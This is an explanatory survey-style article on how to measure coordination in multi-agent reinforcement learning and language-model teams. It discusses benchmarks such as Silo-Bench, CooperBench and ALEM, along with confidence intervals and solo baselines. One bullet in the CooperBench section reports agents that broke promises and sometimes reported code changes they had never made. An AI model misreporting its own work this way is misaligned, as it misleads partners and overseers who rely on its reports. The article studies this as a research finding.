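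Malenfant and Richards saw a similar reversal in trained agents. They tested nine learning methods, including MAPPO, IPPO, SAF, QMIX and a plain policy gradient method, which adjusts a policy directly to raise its expected reward. After training, agents using any of the nine methods opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. But the MAPPO, IPPO and SAF agents earned more total reward than the random agents, because they had learned to open their own doors. An evaluator who looked only at average reward would have concluded that training had improved these teams.

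The other failures were easier to notice. QMIX, the related methods VDN and QTRAN, and COMA lost both the individual and the joint reward. In QMIX, VDN, QTRAN and MAVEN, the agents stopped dropping the key entirely. A low count of key drops can be misleading, because an agent that never picks up the key cannot drop it.

Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. Only the plain policy gradient agents benefited from being told which action they had just taken. These agents also had a form of memory, so they could connect a joint reward with having dropped the key earlier. With this information, they succeeded much more often than random agents, although their results varied widely.

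Learning to drop the key remains difficult because it helps only if the partner has learned to use the key, and the partner keeps changing during training. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction to the policy update that estimates how the joint reward changes as the partner learns. In a version called self-correction, each agent bases the estimate on its own policy, so it does not need access to its partner's, but the designer must separate the individual reward from the joint one.

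The researchers trained the corrected and uncorrected agents for 26,000 episodes, with the last action as an input. All versions reached fairly high rates of joint success, and results varied least with self-correction. The extra input therefore seems to have made the task learnable, while the correction mainly made learning more consistent.

Two further experiments showed more directly that agents can earn more individual reward without succeeding jointly. In one, policy gradient agents trained only on the reward for their own doors collected a larger share of the reward available to them but no longer opened both doors. In the other, the researchers reversed the sign of the self-correction, and the agents competed for the key. Both agents' rewards rose during that training while joint success fell.

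### One answer from every agent

Language models can fail in a similar way when each has to report the same answer. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divided data equally among teams of 2 to 100 agents, all running on the same model. The agents had to exchange information to compute an answer that depended on all the data. The benchmark has 30 tasks at three levels. In level I tasks, such as finding the largest number, the team combines one result from each agent. In level II tasks, agents mainly need data from their neighbours. In level III tasks, such as sorting a list, any agent may need data from any other.

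The main measures are:

- **Share correct (S):** the share of agents that submit the right answer.
- **Full success:** a yes-or-no test that a team passes only if S is 1.
- **Partial correctness (P):** the average quality of the agents' answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Depending on the level, it gives credit for an answer close to the right one, for the correct parts of a sequence or for items in the right order.

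Liu and colleagues ran 1,620 experiments with three models. The table gives percentages averaged over all team sizes and ways of communicating.

| Level | DeepSeek-V3.1: S | P | GPT-OSS-120B: S | P | Qwen3-Next-80B: S | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 62.0 | 88.0 | 27.4 | 56.8 | 20.7 | 44.4 |
| II | 35.1 | 59.7 | 14.5 | 35.3 | 2.9 | 11.9 |
| III | 11.7 | 27.9 | 8.8 | 22.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The paper labels the first figure for each model "success rate", but it appears to be the average share of correct agents. DeepSeek's results for each task and way of communicating cover six team sizes with one run each, so a rate of full success would have to be a multiple of one sixth, but several of the published figures, such as 52% and 99%, are not. The rate of full success can't exceed the average share of correct agents, so DeepSeek's is at most its overall figure of 36.9% and probably lower.

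DeepSeek's average fell from 61.2% with two agents to 18.1% with 100. Unlike a whole-team rate, an average over agents doesn't fall merely because more agents could fail. But the amount of data also grows with the team. A single GPT-OSS agent given all the data for a level I task succeeded 96.7% of the time with the data for two agents and 20.0% of the time with the data for 100.

Liu and colleagues therefore compare each team with a single agent that has the same data. For GPT-OSS, the single agent answered about 89% of the two-agent tasks correctly. Pairs averaged 62% in this comparison and 34% in the paper's main results, so dividing the data clearly lowered accuracy, but it is unclear by how much.

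### What the gap between partial and full correctness implies

DeepSeek's partial correctness in level I exceeds its share of correct agents by 26 points. Liu and colleagues infer that agents usually gather enough information but fail to combine it into the right answer. They call this the "Communication-Reasoning Gap". In level III, teams of 50 or more had no correct agents but still scored 8% to 16% for partial correctness.

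This reading is plausible, but the gap alone does not establish it. An agent that has heard from 97 of 100 teammates may calculate an average close to the right one and get credit for it, even though it is missing data from three teammates.

The execution logs are better evidence, but more mixed. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, of which roughly half failed. The most common problem, found in 112 runs, was that at least one agent submitted an answer before it had enough data. In 90 runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 86 an agent had all the data and still made a mistake. A run could have more than one of these problems. The early answers still support the researchers' broader claim, which counts judging whether the information is sufficient as part of reasoning, but are weaker support for the idea that the agents already had everything they needed.

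The overall gap is also uncertain. DeepSeek's partial correctness averages about 59% over the three levels, but the paper reports 47% overall. The gap is about 22 points if the 59% average is right, or about 10 if the reported figure is.

### One agent short

An all-or-nothing test has the opposite flaw. In one run at level I, 97 of 100 agents submitted 1182, and the other three did not all agree with one another. If 1182 was correct, 97% of the agents were correct, but the team still failed the test, just as it would have if no agent had answered.

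However, agents can agree on a wrong answer. In another run, 86 of 100 agents submitted 146 for a checksum. The paper gives 114 as the right answer in a 100-agent run of the same task. If the two runs used the same data, the 86 agents were wrong.

The all-or-nothing test becomes less informative as teams grow. Suppose a new method raises the share of agents that finish from 90% to 96% in a team of 128. The average number that don't finish falls from about 13 to 5. But if failures are independent, the whole team would still finish in only about 0.5% of episodes, so a test of 50 episodes would probably show a team success rate of 0% both before and after the improvement.

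In the 2024 version of POGEMA, MAMBA was the best of the general multi-agent learning methods on one-off pathfinding tasks, but it solved none of the instances on unfamiliar kinds of map. A developer can't tell from that result whether one agent was stuck or all of them were. The individual rate, which is the share of agents that reach their goals, would distinguish these cases, much as damage and kills show how far a team got on StarCraft maps that no team wins.

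### When part of the job is worth something

A near miss is a failure when the finished parts of the agents' work are useless separately. For example, if each of 64 robots carries a different part of one machine, delivering 63 parts completes 98% of the deliveries but does not produce a working machine. In such tasks, the whole-team rate is the right measure of success, and the average over agents shows only how close the team came.

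Partial completion has value when each agent's job has its own beneficiary. *Hybrid Centralized Distributed Control for Lifelong MAPF over Wireless Connections* (2026) studies agents that receive a new destination whenever they reach one. It reports how many tasks they complete in total by the deadline, because this corresponds to practical measures such as orders dispatched. A late parcel does not harm a customer whose own parcel has already left the warehouse. In Pitanov and colleagues' example of robots driving to charging stations, each robot that arrives can recharge whether or not the others arrive.

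Many jobs lie between these extremes. If 60 of the 64 robots are enough, the team from the start of this section succeeds in 99% of episodes, compared with 27% when it needs all 64. The robots and their individual success rate are the same in both cases.

The hidden-gifts task gives some reward when one door opens and a joint reward when both do, so a pair that opens only one door has partly succeeded. Because sharing the key matters only for the joint reward, an evaluator who wants to know whether agents learned to share should count the episodes in which both doors open.

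Silo-Bench's evaluation rule requires every agent to submit the full answer, but the task itself may not. When the task is to find the largest number, for example, the team has found it as soon as one agent knows it. If a user reads the answer of one agent chosen in advance, only that agent has to be right. If the user takes a majority vote, 97 correct agents out of 100 are more than enough. But if each agent acts on its own answer, one wrong agent may do damage that the others can't undo.

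## Coding and other tasks for teams of language models

A success condition can also mislead about coordination, even when it covers the whole joint goal. A pair may coordinate well but fail because the work is too hard for either agent, or a team may succeed without coordinating because one member did enough alone. Three studies from 2026 show how to separate these cases, mostly by comparing the team with an agent that works alone.

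### Two features in one codebase

Programmers often change the same code at the same time. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has 652 tasks built around this situation, using 12 open-source software libraries. In each task, two agents must add different features to the same library. Each agent reads only the description of its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, so it can't see its partner's changes. The agents can message each other at any time.

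The researchers wrote a combined solution for each group of features and checked that it passes every test, which shows that the features are compatible. But in 77.3% of tasks, the researchers' separate solutions to the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting solutions too.

When both agents have finished, a program merges their changes. If the standard merge doesn't produce code that passes the tests, the program tries keeping both versions of each conflicting passage. If that fails too, a small language model trained for the purpose tries to reconcile them. The pair fails if the conflict remains. Otherwise the tests for both features run on the merged code, and the pair succeeds only if the code passes all of them, regardless of which agent wrote which part.

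Two agents can coordinate well and still fail this test if one of them writes faulty code. The researchers therefore also ran a solo condition, in which one agent builds both features. It faces the same tests but can't misunderstand a partner and doesn't have to merge separate code. The success rates below are the paper's counts of solved tasks divided by 652.

| Model | Solo success rate | Cooperative success rate | Retention |
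|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 0.60 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 0.68 |

MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3-Coder look equally good in pairs. The solo rates show that MiniMax-M2 is much better at programming alone, but it loses nearly all of that advantage when it works with a copy of itself.

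The paper's abstract reports that overall success rates are 30% lower when agents cooperate, while its introduction reports rates about 50% lower for the two leading models. Based on the counts of solved tasks across all five models, pairs solved 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The models date from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### How much ability survives cooperation

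Khatua and colleagues introduce retention because a gap in percentage points doesn't account for the model's starting score. A model that falls from 50% to 30% and one that falls from 80% to 60% both lose 20 points, but the first loses 40% of its capability (20/50) and the second only 25% (20/80).

Dividing the cooperative rate by the solo rate would be enough to show this. The researchers also adjust for difficulty. They rate a task by the share of models that failed it alone, rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and sort the tasks into ten bands of equal width. Plotting a model's success rate in each band gives one curve for solo work and another for cooperation. Then

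retention = area under the cooperative curve / area under the solo curve

Each band has the same width, so a band with few tasks can count as much as one with many. This is why GPT-5 has a retention of 0.64, although its pairs solved only 58% as many tasks as its single agents. Retention for all the models together is 0.59, a loss of 41%.

The retention ratio is unreliable when the solo score is low. Qwen3-30B has the highest retention, but it solved only 41 tasks alone and 30 in pairs, so it had few tasks to lose, and a few lucky runs could change its position. Luck can also affect the difficulty ratings, because they come from the same solo runs as the solo curve. If several models solved a task alone by luck, the task counts as easy, and even a second round of solo runs would probably score lower on it. The paper finds the largest gap between solo and cooperative work on tasks of medium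 difficulty. This is partly because the hardest tasks are, by definition, those that the fewest models solved alone, which leaves little room for a gap.

### Why the pairs failed

The solo results also limit how many failures poor coordination can explain. Pairs of GPT-5 agents failed 469 tasks, and single GPT-5 agents failed 337. If pairs also fail every task that a single agent fails, poor coordination accounts for only 132 of the pairs' failures, or 28%.

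The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each to one of three causes:

- **Expectation (42%):** one agent explained clearly what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent did not do what it had promised, and sometimes reported changes that it had never made.
- **Communication (26%):** the agents failed to exchange what they needed to know, for example because one never answered the other's question.

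These shares add up to 100% without including ordinary programming errors, although the solo results suggest that there were many. The shares are therefore best read as a breakdown of the coordination problems in these runs. With only 50 runs, each share is uncertain by 12 to 14 percentage points, so the order of the causes could differ in a larger sample.

Messages did not raise any model's success rate by a statistically significant amount, even though some agents spent up to 20% of their steps on them. The messages did reduce merge conflicts. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% for other pairs.

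The generous merging procedure may explain part of this. The paper lists results after each stage of merging. The final figures match the cooperative success rates, so the earlier ones are presumably success rates too. With the standard merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. After both repair stages, the rate was 27.9% with or without messages. The repairs fixed the clashes that messages would have prevented, so messages would have helped GPT-5 in a project that used only the standard merge.

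The repairs can't resolve a disagreement about what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to add options to the same function. They exchanged ten messages, almost all about files and line numbers, but never confirmed the default value of one option. One agent reported the wrong default, its partner didn't notice, and the task failed.

In a smaller test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought another feature that had to work, some of this fall would occur even without coordination problems. Assuming independent failures, a 68.6% success rate with two agents implies about 83% for each agent, and so 57% with three and 47% with four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that coordination problems grow as agents are added. Giving one agent three or four features would show how much these problems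 reduce success.

### Base and coordination rewards in a survival game

CooperBench requires both features to work. Teams can score more easily without coordinating under a looser rule that credits the team with anything any member achieves. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) uses this looser rule in ALEM, a survival game. A warrior, a forager and a miner gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels, for up to 10,000 steps. Each agent can attempt the others' special tasks but is less likely to succeed.

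The game has 93 achievements. The team earns the reward for each one once per episode, as soon as any agent unlocks it. The 27 coordination achievements reward joint acts, such as mining the same rock in the same step or completing a job within a few steps of a teammate starting it. They are worth up to 159 points. The other 66, the base achievements, are worth up to 217.

Under the rules given to the models, a single agent can earn most of the base achievements, such as collecting wood, building a table, making an iron pickaxe or defeating a zombie. The exceptions include diamond tools and armour, which two agents must make together, and rubies and sapphires, which can only be mined with a diamond pickaxe. A team that never coordinated could therefore earn at most 217 of the 376 points, or 58%, and in practice somewhat less.

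No team in the study came close to that limit. The best language model earned 18.1% of the total on the easiest setting, and a scripted team with full knowledge of the world earned 31.1%. So none of the totals alone is evidence that a team coordinated even once. Tessera and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two kinds of reward separately. The table gives their results for the hardest setting, with each score as a percentage of the maximum for its category. Every team consisted of three copies of one model.

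| Team | Base | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.3 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 6.3 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 5.1 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 4.7 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
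| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Agents trained in the game for a billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three of the researchers (one session) | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.4 ranks second among the language models by total points but ties with Llama 3.3 70B for tenth on coordination. It earned about 26 points for base achievements and 7 for coordination, while Gemma 4 26B earned about 13 and 15. GPT-5.4 leads Gemma by 32 to 28 in total, although Gemma earned more than twice as many points for coordination.

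A mixed team can also lose coordination while its total reward barely changes. The researchers compared a team of three differently sized Gemma models with the average of what those models scored alongside their own copies. The mixed team's total was 0.1 percentage points higher, but its coordination score was 1.3 points lower and its base score 1.1 points higher. All six mixed teams lost coordination reward, by an average of 3.3 points. Unfamiliar partners were also a problem for language models in the signalling games.

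Removing messages cut Gemini's coordination score from 17.5 to 5.3 but its base score only from 13.8 to 11.6, which is good evidence that the coordination score depends on interaction between the agents. But the coordination score counts each achievement only once, so a team that mines stone together once gets the same credit as a team that does so whenever the chance arises. The score therefore measures the variety of joint acts a team managed, and is a poor measure of how reliably the team can repeat them.

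The researchers also tested Gemma 4 31B alone in the same underlying world. The single agent earned 28 points, or 12.8% of the base reward, while the full team of three earned 16 points, or 7.3%, on the hardest setting. Coordination reward added about 14 points to the team's total, bringing it to roughly 30, barely more than the single agent earned with no coordination reward available.

The fall from 12.8% to 7.3% comes partly from the time agents spent on joint tasks, and not only from agents getting in each other's way. In another experiment, Gemma teams that received the general rules of the game but no explanation of the joint tasks scored 10.1 on base achievements and 0.7 on coordination. Adding the coordination rules and hints raised the coordination score to 8.8 and lowered the base score to 7.3. An evaluator who compared only base scores would conclude that the extra information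 had made the team worse.

### A reward for the best member

In ALEM, one agent can earn part of the team's score. In some tasks, one agent can earn all of it. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, used reinforcement learning to train teams of small language models that decide for themselves when to work alone and when to send or read messages. Every agent on a team receives the same reward:

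R = S × (1 − 0.25 × cost)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The cost is the share of its token allowance that the team used. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word or part of one.

A mean reward of 0.75 can describe very different teams. A team that always succeeds but uses every token earns 1 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.75 in each episode. A team that succeeds in 75% of episodes and uses almost no tokens averages 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 as well. For a mean reward J and a success rate p, the limits from the first section become

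J ≤ p ≤ J / 0.75

In one of the study's tasks, teams had a mean reward of 0.793 near the end of training. That is consistent with any success rate from 79.3% to 100%, and the actual rate was 89.4%. In a variant that rewarded each agent only for its own success, the success rate was nearly the same, at 89.3%, but the mean reward was 0.198. It was about a quarter as high because at most one of the four agents could earn the reward in each episode.

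Jha and colleagues give reasons for each part of the design. Adding up the agents' results would give larger teams a higher reward simply for being larger. Averaging them would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately and then argue for its answer. Measuring token use as a share of the allowance treats teams of all sizes alike and discourages redundant messages. Failed teams receive no penalty for token use, because otherwise they would get a higher reward by giving up early. Since a success always earns at least 0.75 and a failure earns nothing, a team can never gain more by saving tokens than by solving the problem.

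These are good reasons for a training reward. The researchers add that, with this reward, extra agents help only if they contribute. But an agent can contribute without any joint work, because S records what the best member achieved. If each agent succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, then N agents that never communicate produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

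With q at 50%, four agents would succeed 94% of the time. The researchers make the same calculation and treat independent attempts as the baseline that a trained team has to beat.

### Searching a maze and sorting numbers

Their maze task shows how high that baseline can be. Each of four agents starts in the same room of its own copy of a branching maze, and the team succeeds when any of them finds the exit. Agents can help by messaging teammates about which branches are taken or exhausted. The table gives success rates on 32 new mazes, averaged over six runs.

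| Training | Messages allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | Yes | 89.6% |
| Reward for own success only | Yes | 90.6% |
| Shared team reward | No | 70.3% |
| Solo training, best of four separate attempts | No | 80.2% |

The agents could therefore have achieved most of the 89.6% without working together. Communication may have added the other 9.4 percentage points, which is the lead over the solo agents, but this lead was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. With six agents, the lead was 7.3 points and remained significant. With eight, it was only 0.5 points, and with 12 the solo agents were slightly ahead, because by then separate attempts nearly always found the exit.

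The communicating team's lead is larger, at 19 points, when compared with the version that had no messages, but some of that lead comes from taking away messages that the agents had learned to rely on. The agents in that version had first learned from demonstrations in which explorers sent messages. Before reinforcement learning began, they scored only 69.8%, against 81.8% for the solo agents, whose demonstrations had no messages.

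Overlap in the rooms agents explored, a process measure, was roughly half as large in communicating teams as in teams without messages, which supports the claim that messages helped the agents divide the search. Communicating teams also succeeded about equally often wherever the exit was, while teams without messages did much worse when it was behind the last door listed at the first junction.

In the other task, each agent holds one number, and the team succeeds if any agent submits the complete sorted list. This task requires cooperation, so S is good evidence of joint work, unlike in the maze. Teams trained on the shared reward succeeded in 93.2% of episodes. With rewards for individual success, the rate was 12.5%, because agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers and many never sent their own. But S doesn't show that every agent learned the answer, which Silo-Bench requires.

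### One agent with the whole budget

Each of these scores needs a comparison with one agent that does the same task with the same total budget. Otherwise a team may score higher because it had more attempts, steps or tokens.

In CooperBench, each agent may take 100 actions, so a pair can take 200. If the solo agent had the usual limit of 100, the pairs did worse despite being allowed twice as many actions. Giving the solo agent more actions would probably not change the result much, since the researchers saw no improvement when they raised the limit. In ALEM, a team of three takes three actions per step and a lone agent takes one, so the near tie in points between Gemma's team and a single Gemma agent makes the team look better than it was.

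The maze study comes closest to equal budgets. Solo and team training used the same number of agent runs per update, and each agent had 8,192 tokens at test time. But four separate attempts are a weaker baseline than one agent with all 32,768 tokens, because separate agents can explore the same dead end four times, while one agent that continues its search can remember where it has been. Jha and colleagues mention that in Avalon-M1, a system in which one agent hires and directs others, a single agent with more time to think recovered about three fifths of the team's gain for the same number of tokens. The 9.4-point lead in the maze shows, at most, that four agents do better when they talk, not that they do better than one agent with their combined budget.

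A solo comparison is possible even for some tasks that seem to rule it out. Jha and colleagues report none for the sorting task, because an agent that knows one number can't list four. But an evaluator could give all four numbers to one agent, as the Silo-Bench researchers did with their data. Sorting four numbers is easy, so the agent would probably succeed almost every time, and the team's 93.2% would mean that having to pass the numbers around lowers success only slightly.

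A team that performs worse than a single agent may still be worth using if it finishes sooner. Two programmers can work at the same time, as can four explorers searching different branches. For such teams, the evaluator should also compare what the team and the single agent achieve by the same deadline, because a comparison at equal token budgets doesn't measure speed.

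## How to choose and report measures of coordination

Gorsane and colleagues found 25 metrics in the 75 papers they examined. Half of the papers reported win rates, 31.3% reported returns and 14.6% reported rewards. For 19 of the 29 environments in these papers, researchers used only one type of metric, so readers could not check whether return and success would rank the methods in the same order. Researchers seem to choose metrics more by habit than by the question under study. About 81% of the results on the StarCraft benchmark SMAC were win rates, while returns and rewards made up most of the results in the family of environments that includes simple spread.

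### The same data with fewer maps

Gorsane and colleagues also reanalysed the original SMAC results, which cover four learning methods with five training runs each. Across all 14 maps, QMIX did better than VDN, a simpler method that adds up each agent's value estimate. When the researchers kept only six maps, two from each level of difficulty, QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN appeared to learn from less experience. Papers often used about six maps, so a researcher could have published either result.

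A single subset shows why benchmark designers should fix the maps, though not how often the ranking would change. Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) cite the reanalysis in *MARL-BattleGrounds*, which introduces a battle game for teams of five where every entrant plays on the same five test maps.

Gorsane and colleagues propose a standard protocol in which researchers train each method ten times and test it on 32 episodes every 10,000 steps. Researchers report the return and the environment's own metric, such as win rate, with 95% confidence intervals. They then test the best joint policy from training on 320 new episodes.

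The new episodes matter because the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Suppose a team succeeds half the time at each of 41 checkpoints during training. If it plays 32 episodes at each, its best checkpoint will typically show a success rate of nearly 70%. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) also reports the best of 41 checkpoints, but it averages 1,000 episodes at each one, so luck inflates its best score much less.

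The protocol's combined score for several tasks has two weaknesses. It uses only the returns, so the win rate doesn't affect the overall ranking. It also depends on which methods are compared, because the protocol rescales each return between the lowest and highest among them. If three methods return 12, 15 and 20 on a task, they score 0, 0.375 and 1. If a fourth method that returns 0 is added, the same three score 0.6, 0.75 and 1.

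### Practice since the survey

*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 further papers from April to December 2022 and found little improvement. A fifth of them did not state how results were averaged. Reporting of spread had also hardly changed. The paper gives 33.8% before and 31% after, apparently the shares of papers that left it out.

No comparable count seems to exist for 2025 and 2026, but some individual papers follow parts of the protocol. *GARDEN* (2026) trains each policy ten times, and *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) uses 30 runs. *MAGIC* (2026) and *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026) still use five runs. The flow-matching paper reports both return and win rate on StarCraft, as the protocol recommends, while *MAGIC* relies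 mainly on win rate for StarCraft and on return for particle environments.

Adding more runs does not fix a measure that fails to capture the goal. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) uses 25 runs, but it decides which of them have learned simple spread using a return threshold of −25. The imaginary team that hovers 0.12 from every landmark would easily pass this threshold without ever covering a landmark.

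### A success rate with no finished buildings

A reported success rate may not measure how often a team succeeded. *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of language model agents that build structures from a blueprint. Its "Task Success Rate" measures how accurately the finished structure matches the blueprint, block by block. In tasks that divided the materials between agents, the paper's method raised this rate from 21.5% to 32.8% on one of two platforms.

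The 32.8% score measures block accuracy and could be very different from the share of buildings completed. A team could get that score by placing about a third of the blocks correctly in every building and completing none, or by completing 32.8% of its buildings and placing nothing in the others. The average number of "completion steps" also fell, from 184 to 134, but a team can save steps by leaving a building unfinished. Block accuracy may be a sensible measure of building, as long as its name makes clear what it counts.

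### Write the joint goal as a test

An evaluator can avoid this confusion by writing the joint goal as a test that anyone could run on the record of an episode. The test should state what must be true, for which agents and by when. For the Minecraft task, the test might be "every block in the blueprint is in place after 500 actions".

The evaluator then has to decide whether partial completion has value. In an experiment where two agents each had to reach an exit, Molinghen and colleagues reported the exit rate (the share of agents that got out) and the joint success rate (the share of episodes in which both did). As in pathfinding, the exit rate belongs among the main results if one agent's exit has value without the other's, and is otherwise only a diagnostic.

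### Fix thresholds first, then vary them

Most tests include a cutoff, such as a time limit or a minimum score. An evaluator who sets it after seeing the results can pick one that favours a preferred team, so it is better to set it beforehand. It is also better to publish the results at a few other cutoffs, because a different failure threshold can reverse a comparison, as it did for the bridge in the signalling games.

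The threshold should also come from the task. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) derives its threshold from the returns of the team under test. The threshold is either a low percentile of those returns or μ − kσ, where μ and σ are their mean and standard deviation and k sets how far below the mean the threshold lies.

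This suits their purpose, which is to compare ways of finding starting positions that make a given team fail, but it would not suit a comparison of teams. If each team's threshold is its own 5th percentile, about 5% of its episodes will count as failures however good or bad the team is.

### Report failures alongside the average

Gross and colleagues give an example of average reward and failure rate rising together. In their Coin Collector game, agents lose points when they fail to collect coins. For one set of trained agents, every method of choosing starting positions other than random choice raised the average reward, by 10% to 29%. The failure rate also rose, from 8.6% to between 13.2% and 25%, because the selected episodes were more extreme in both directions.

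An evaluator can publish the success rate p with the mean returns of successful and failed episodes, m_S and m_F. Readers can then recompute the overall mean and see whether a difference between two teams comes from p, m_S or m_F.

But m_F can still mix minor failures with disasters. For safety-critical tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends also reporting the average loss in the worst share of cases. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes fail and the others lose nothing. If each failure loses 20 points, the average loss over the worst 10% is 20. If nine failures lose 20 points and one loses 1,000, the average is 118, although the failure rate is still 10%. Any harm the reward leaves out, such as damage to equipment, needs its own line in the report.

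### Count interactions against opportunities

A process measure also needs a denominator. Hawili and colleagues count events per 100 time steps because their games differ in length, but teams may still differ in how many chances they had to cooperate. In 90 games, no two agents on a team running on the language model Qwen3.5-9B ever shared a kill, while their opponents shared 8.5 per game. But the Qwen team made only five kills in all 90 games, so its agents had very few chances to share one.

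The choice of denominator can also understate an improvement. Jian and colleagues report the share of resolved problems that agents resolved without asking for help, which rose from 43.5% to 76.5% in the tasks with divided materials. This measure excludes unresolved problems. The agents also resolved more problems overall (78.1%, up from 50.2%), so the share of all problems that they resolved without asking for help rose from about 22% to about 60%.

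Reporting the number of events and the number of opportunities separately is safest, because poor coordination can create more opportunities, as repeated conflicts do in STAT.

### Add the comparisons that the claim needs

If the claim is that agents achieve more together than alone, the report needs a solo baseline with the same total budget. It can give the result as a difference or as a ratio such as retention. If the claim is that the agents can cooperate with others, the report needs tests with unfamiliar partners, which are unnecessary for a claim about one fixed team.

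Hawili and colleagues show how to measure the effect of an unfamiliar partner on a team. They replaced one of the five agents in their strongest team with an agent that had learned by another method. Every mixed team played from the same starting positions as the original, so the replacement was the only difference. In 24 of 25 cases, the mixed team did worse by between 0.8 and 7.2 points per game, in a game that teams win by reaching 20. The other four agents did not adjust their positions to the new agent.

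When the partners are people, their ratings of the team are also useful. An expert player joined four of these agents, and the mixed team won two of its three games. The player still rated the team's fluency, trustworthiness and predictability at 1 out of 7, a problem that the game results did not reveal. The ratings came from one person, who had designed the game, so they may not hold for other players.

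### How many episodes a claim needs

When a team has no failures in 50 test episodes, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is why some results for the signalling games are reported as 0.00 ± 0.00. But a team that fails in 5% of episodes still has an 8% chance of playing 50 episodes without a failure.

The Wilson interval deals with this better. For k failures in n episodes, with q = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

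[ q + z²/(2n) ± z·√( q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

With no failures, the upper limit reduces to z²/(n + z²). For 50 episodes that is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%.

An evaluator who wants only an upper limit on the failure rate can instead find the rate at which a team would have a 5% chance of recording no failures. A team that fails 1% of the time gets through 299 episodes without a failure with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So about 300 episodes without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. The Wilson interval, which also sets a lower limit, requires 381 such episodes to support the same claim.

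| Episodes, all without failure | Upper limit of the Wilson interval | One-sided upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10.7% | 8.9% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 400 | 1.0% | 0.7% |

A single failure in 300 episodes raises the upper Wilson limit on the failure rate to 1.9%. An evaluator comparing two teams needs about 430 episodes from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 90% and 95%.

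### Count runs before episodes

All these figures assume that the episodes are independent. Episodes from one training run are not independent evidence about the training method, because they share whatever the agents happened to learn. (If the policies and the environment are both deterministic, repeated episodes from the same start are just copies.)

Suppose a method produces ten teams, and each plays 100 episodes. Nine teams never fail and one always does. If the evaluator treats the 1,000 episodes as independent, the failure rate is 10% with a Wilson interval of 8% to 12%. But the method produced only ten teams, one of which failed, so the interval for the method is 2% to 40%.

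The right interval depends on the claim. A developer who will deploy one particular trained team needs an interval computed over new episodes with that team, while a researcher who claims that a method works needs one computed over training runs. The tournament in *MARL-BattleGrounds* trains each entrant once, so its intervals show how far a rating would move if the same trained agents played new games, but not how far it would move if the entrant were trained again.

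*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) describes a cluster bootstrap that evaluators can use when a study has several runs. The bootstrap draws runs at random with replacement, then draws agents within each selected run. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The same method works for episodes within runs. Resampling a single run cannot show how much another run would differ.

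Gross and colleagues repeat each testing experiment 25 times. Because rewards within a repetition are not independent, they treat the repetition as the unit of analysis when they compare average rewards. They don't apply this principle when they compare failure rates, for which they pool all the episodes.

Too few runs can also make results look more certain than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measured a 95% margin of error of about 90% of the mean score with two runs, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, though, the 95% interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three happened to have similar scores.

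### What the interquartile mean removes

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Gorsane and colleagues recommend it for combining scores across tasks because it is less affected by extreme scores than an ordinary mean and varies less from sample to sample than a median. Small samples can make comparisons unreliable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a study of Atari games in which comparing averages of five runs made a useless change look beneficial about half the time.

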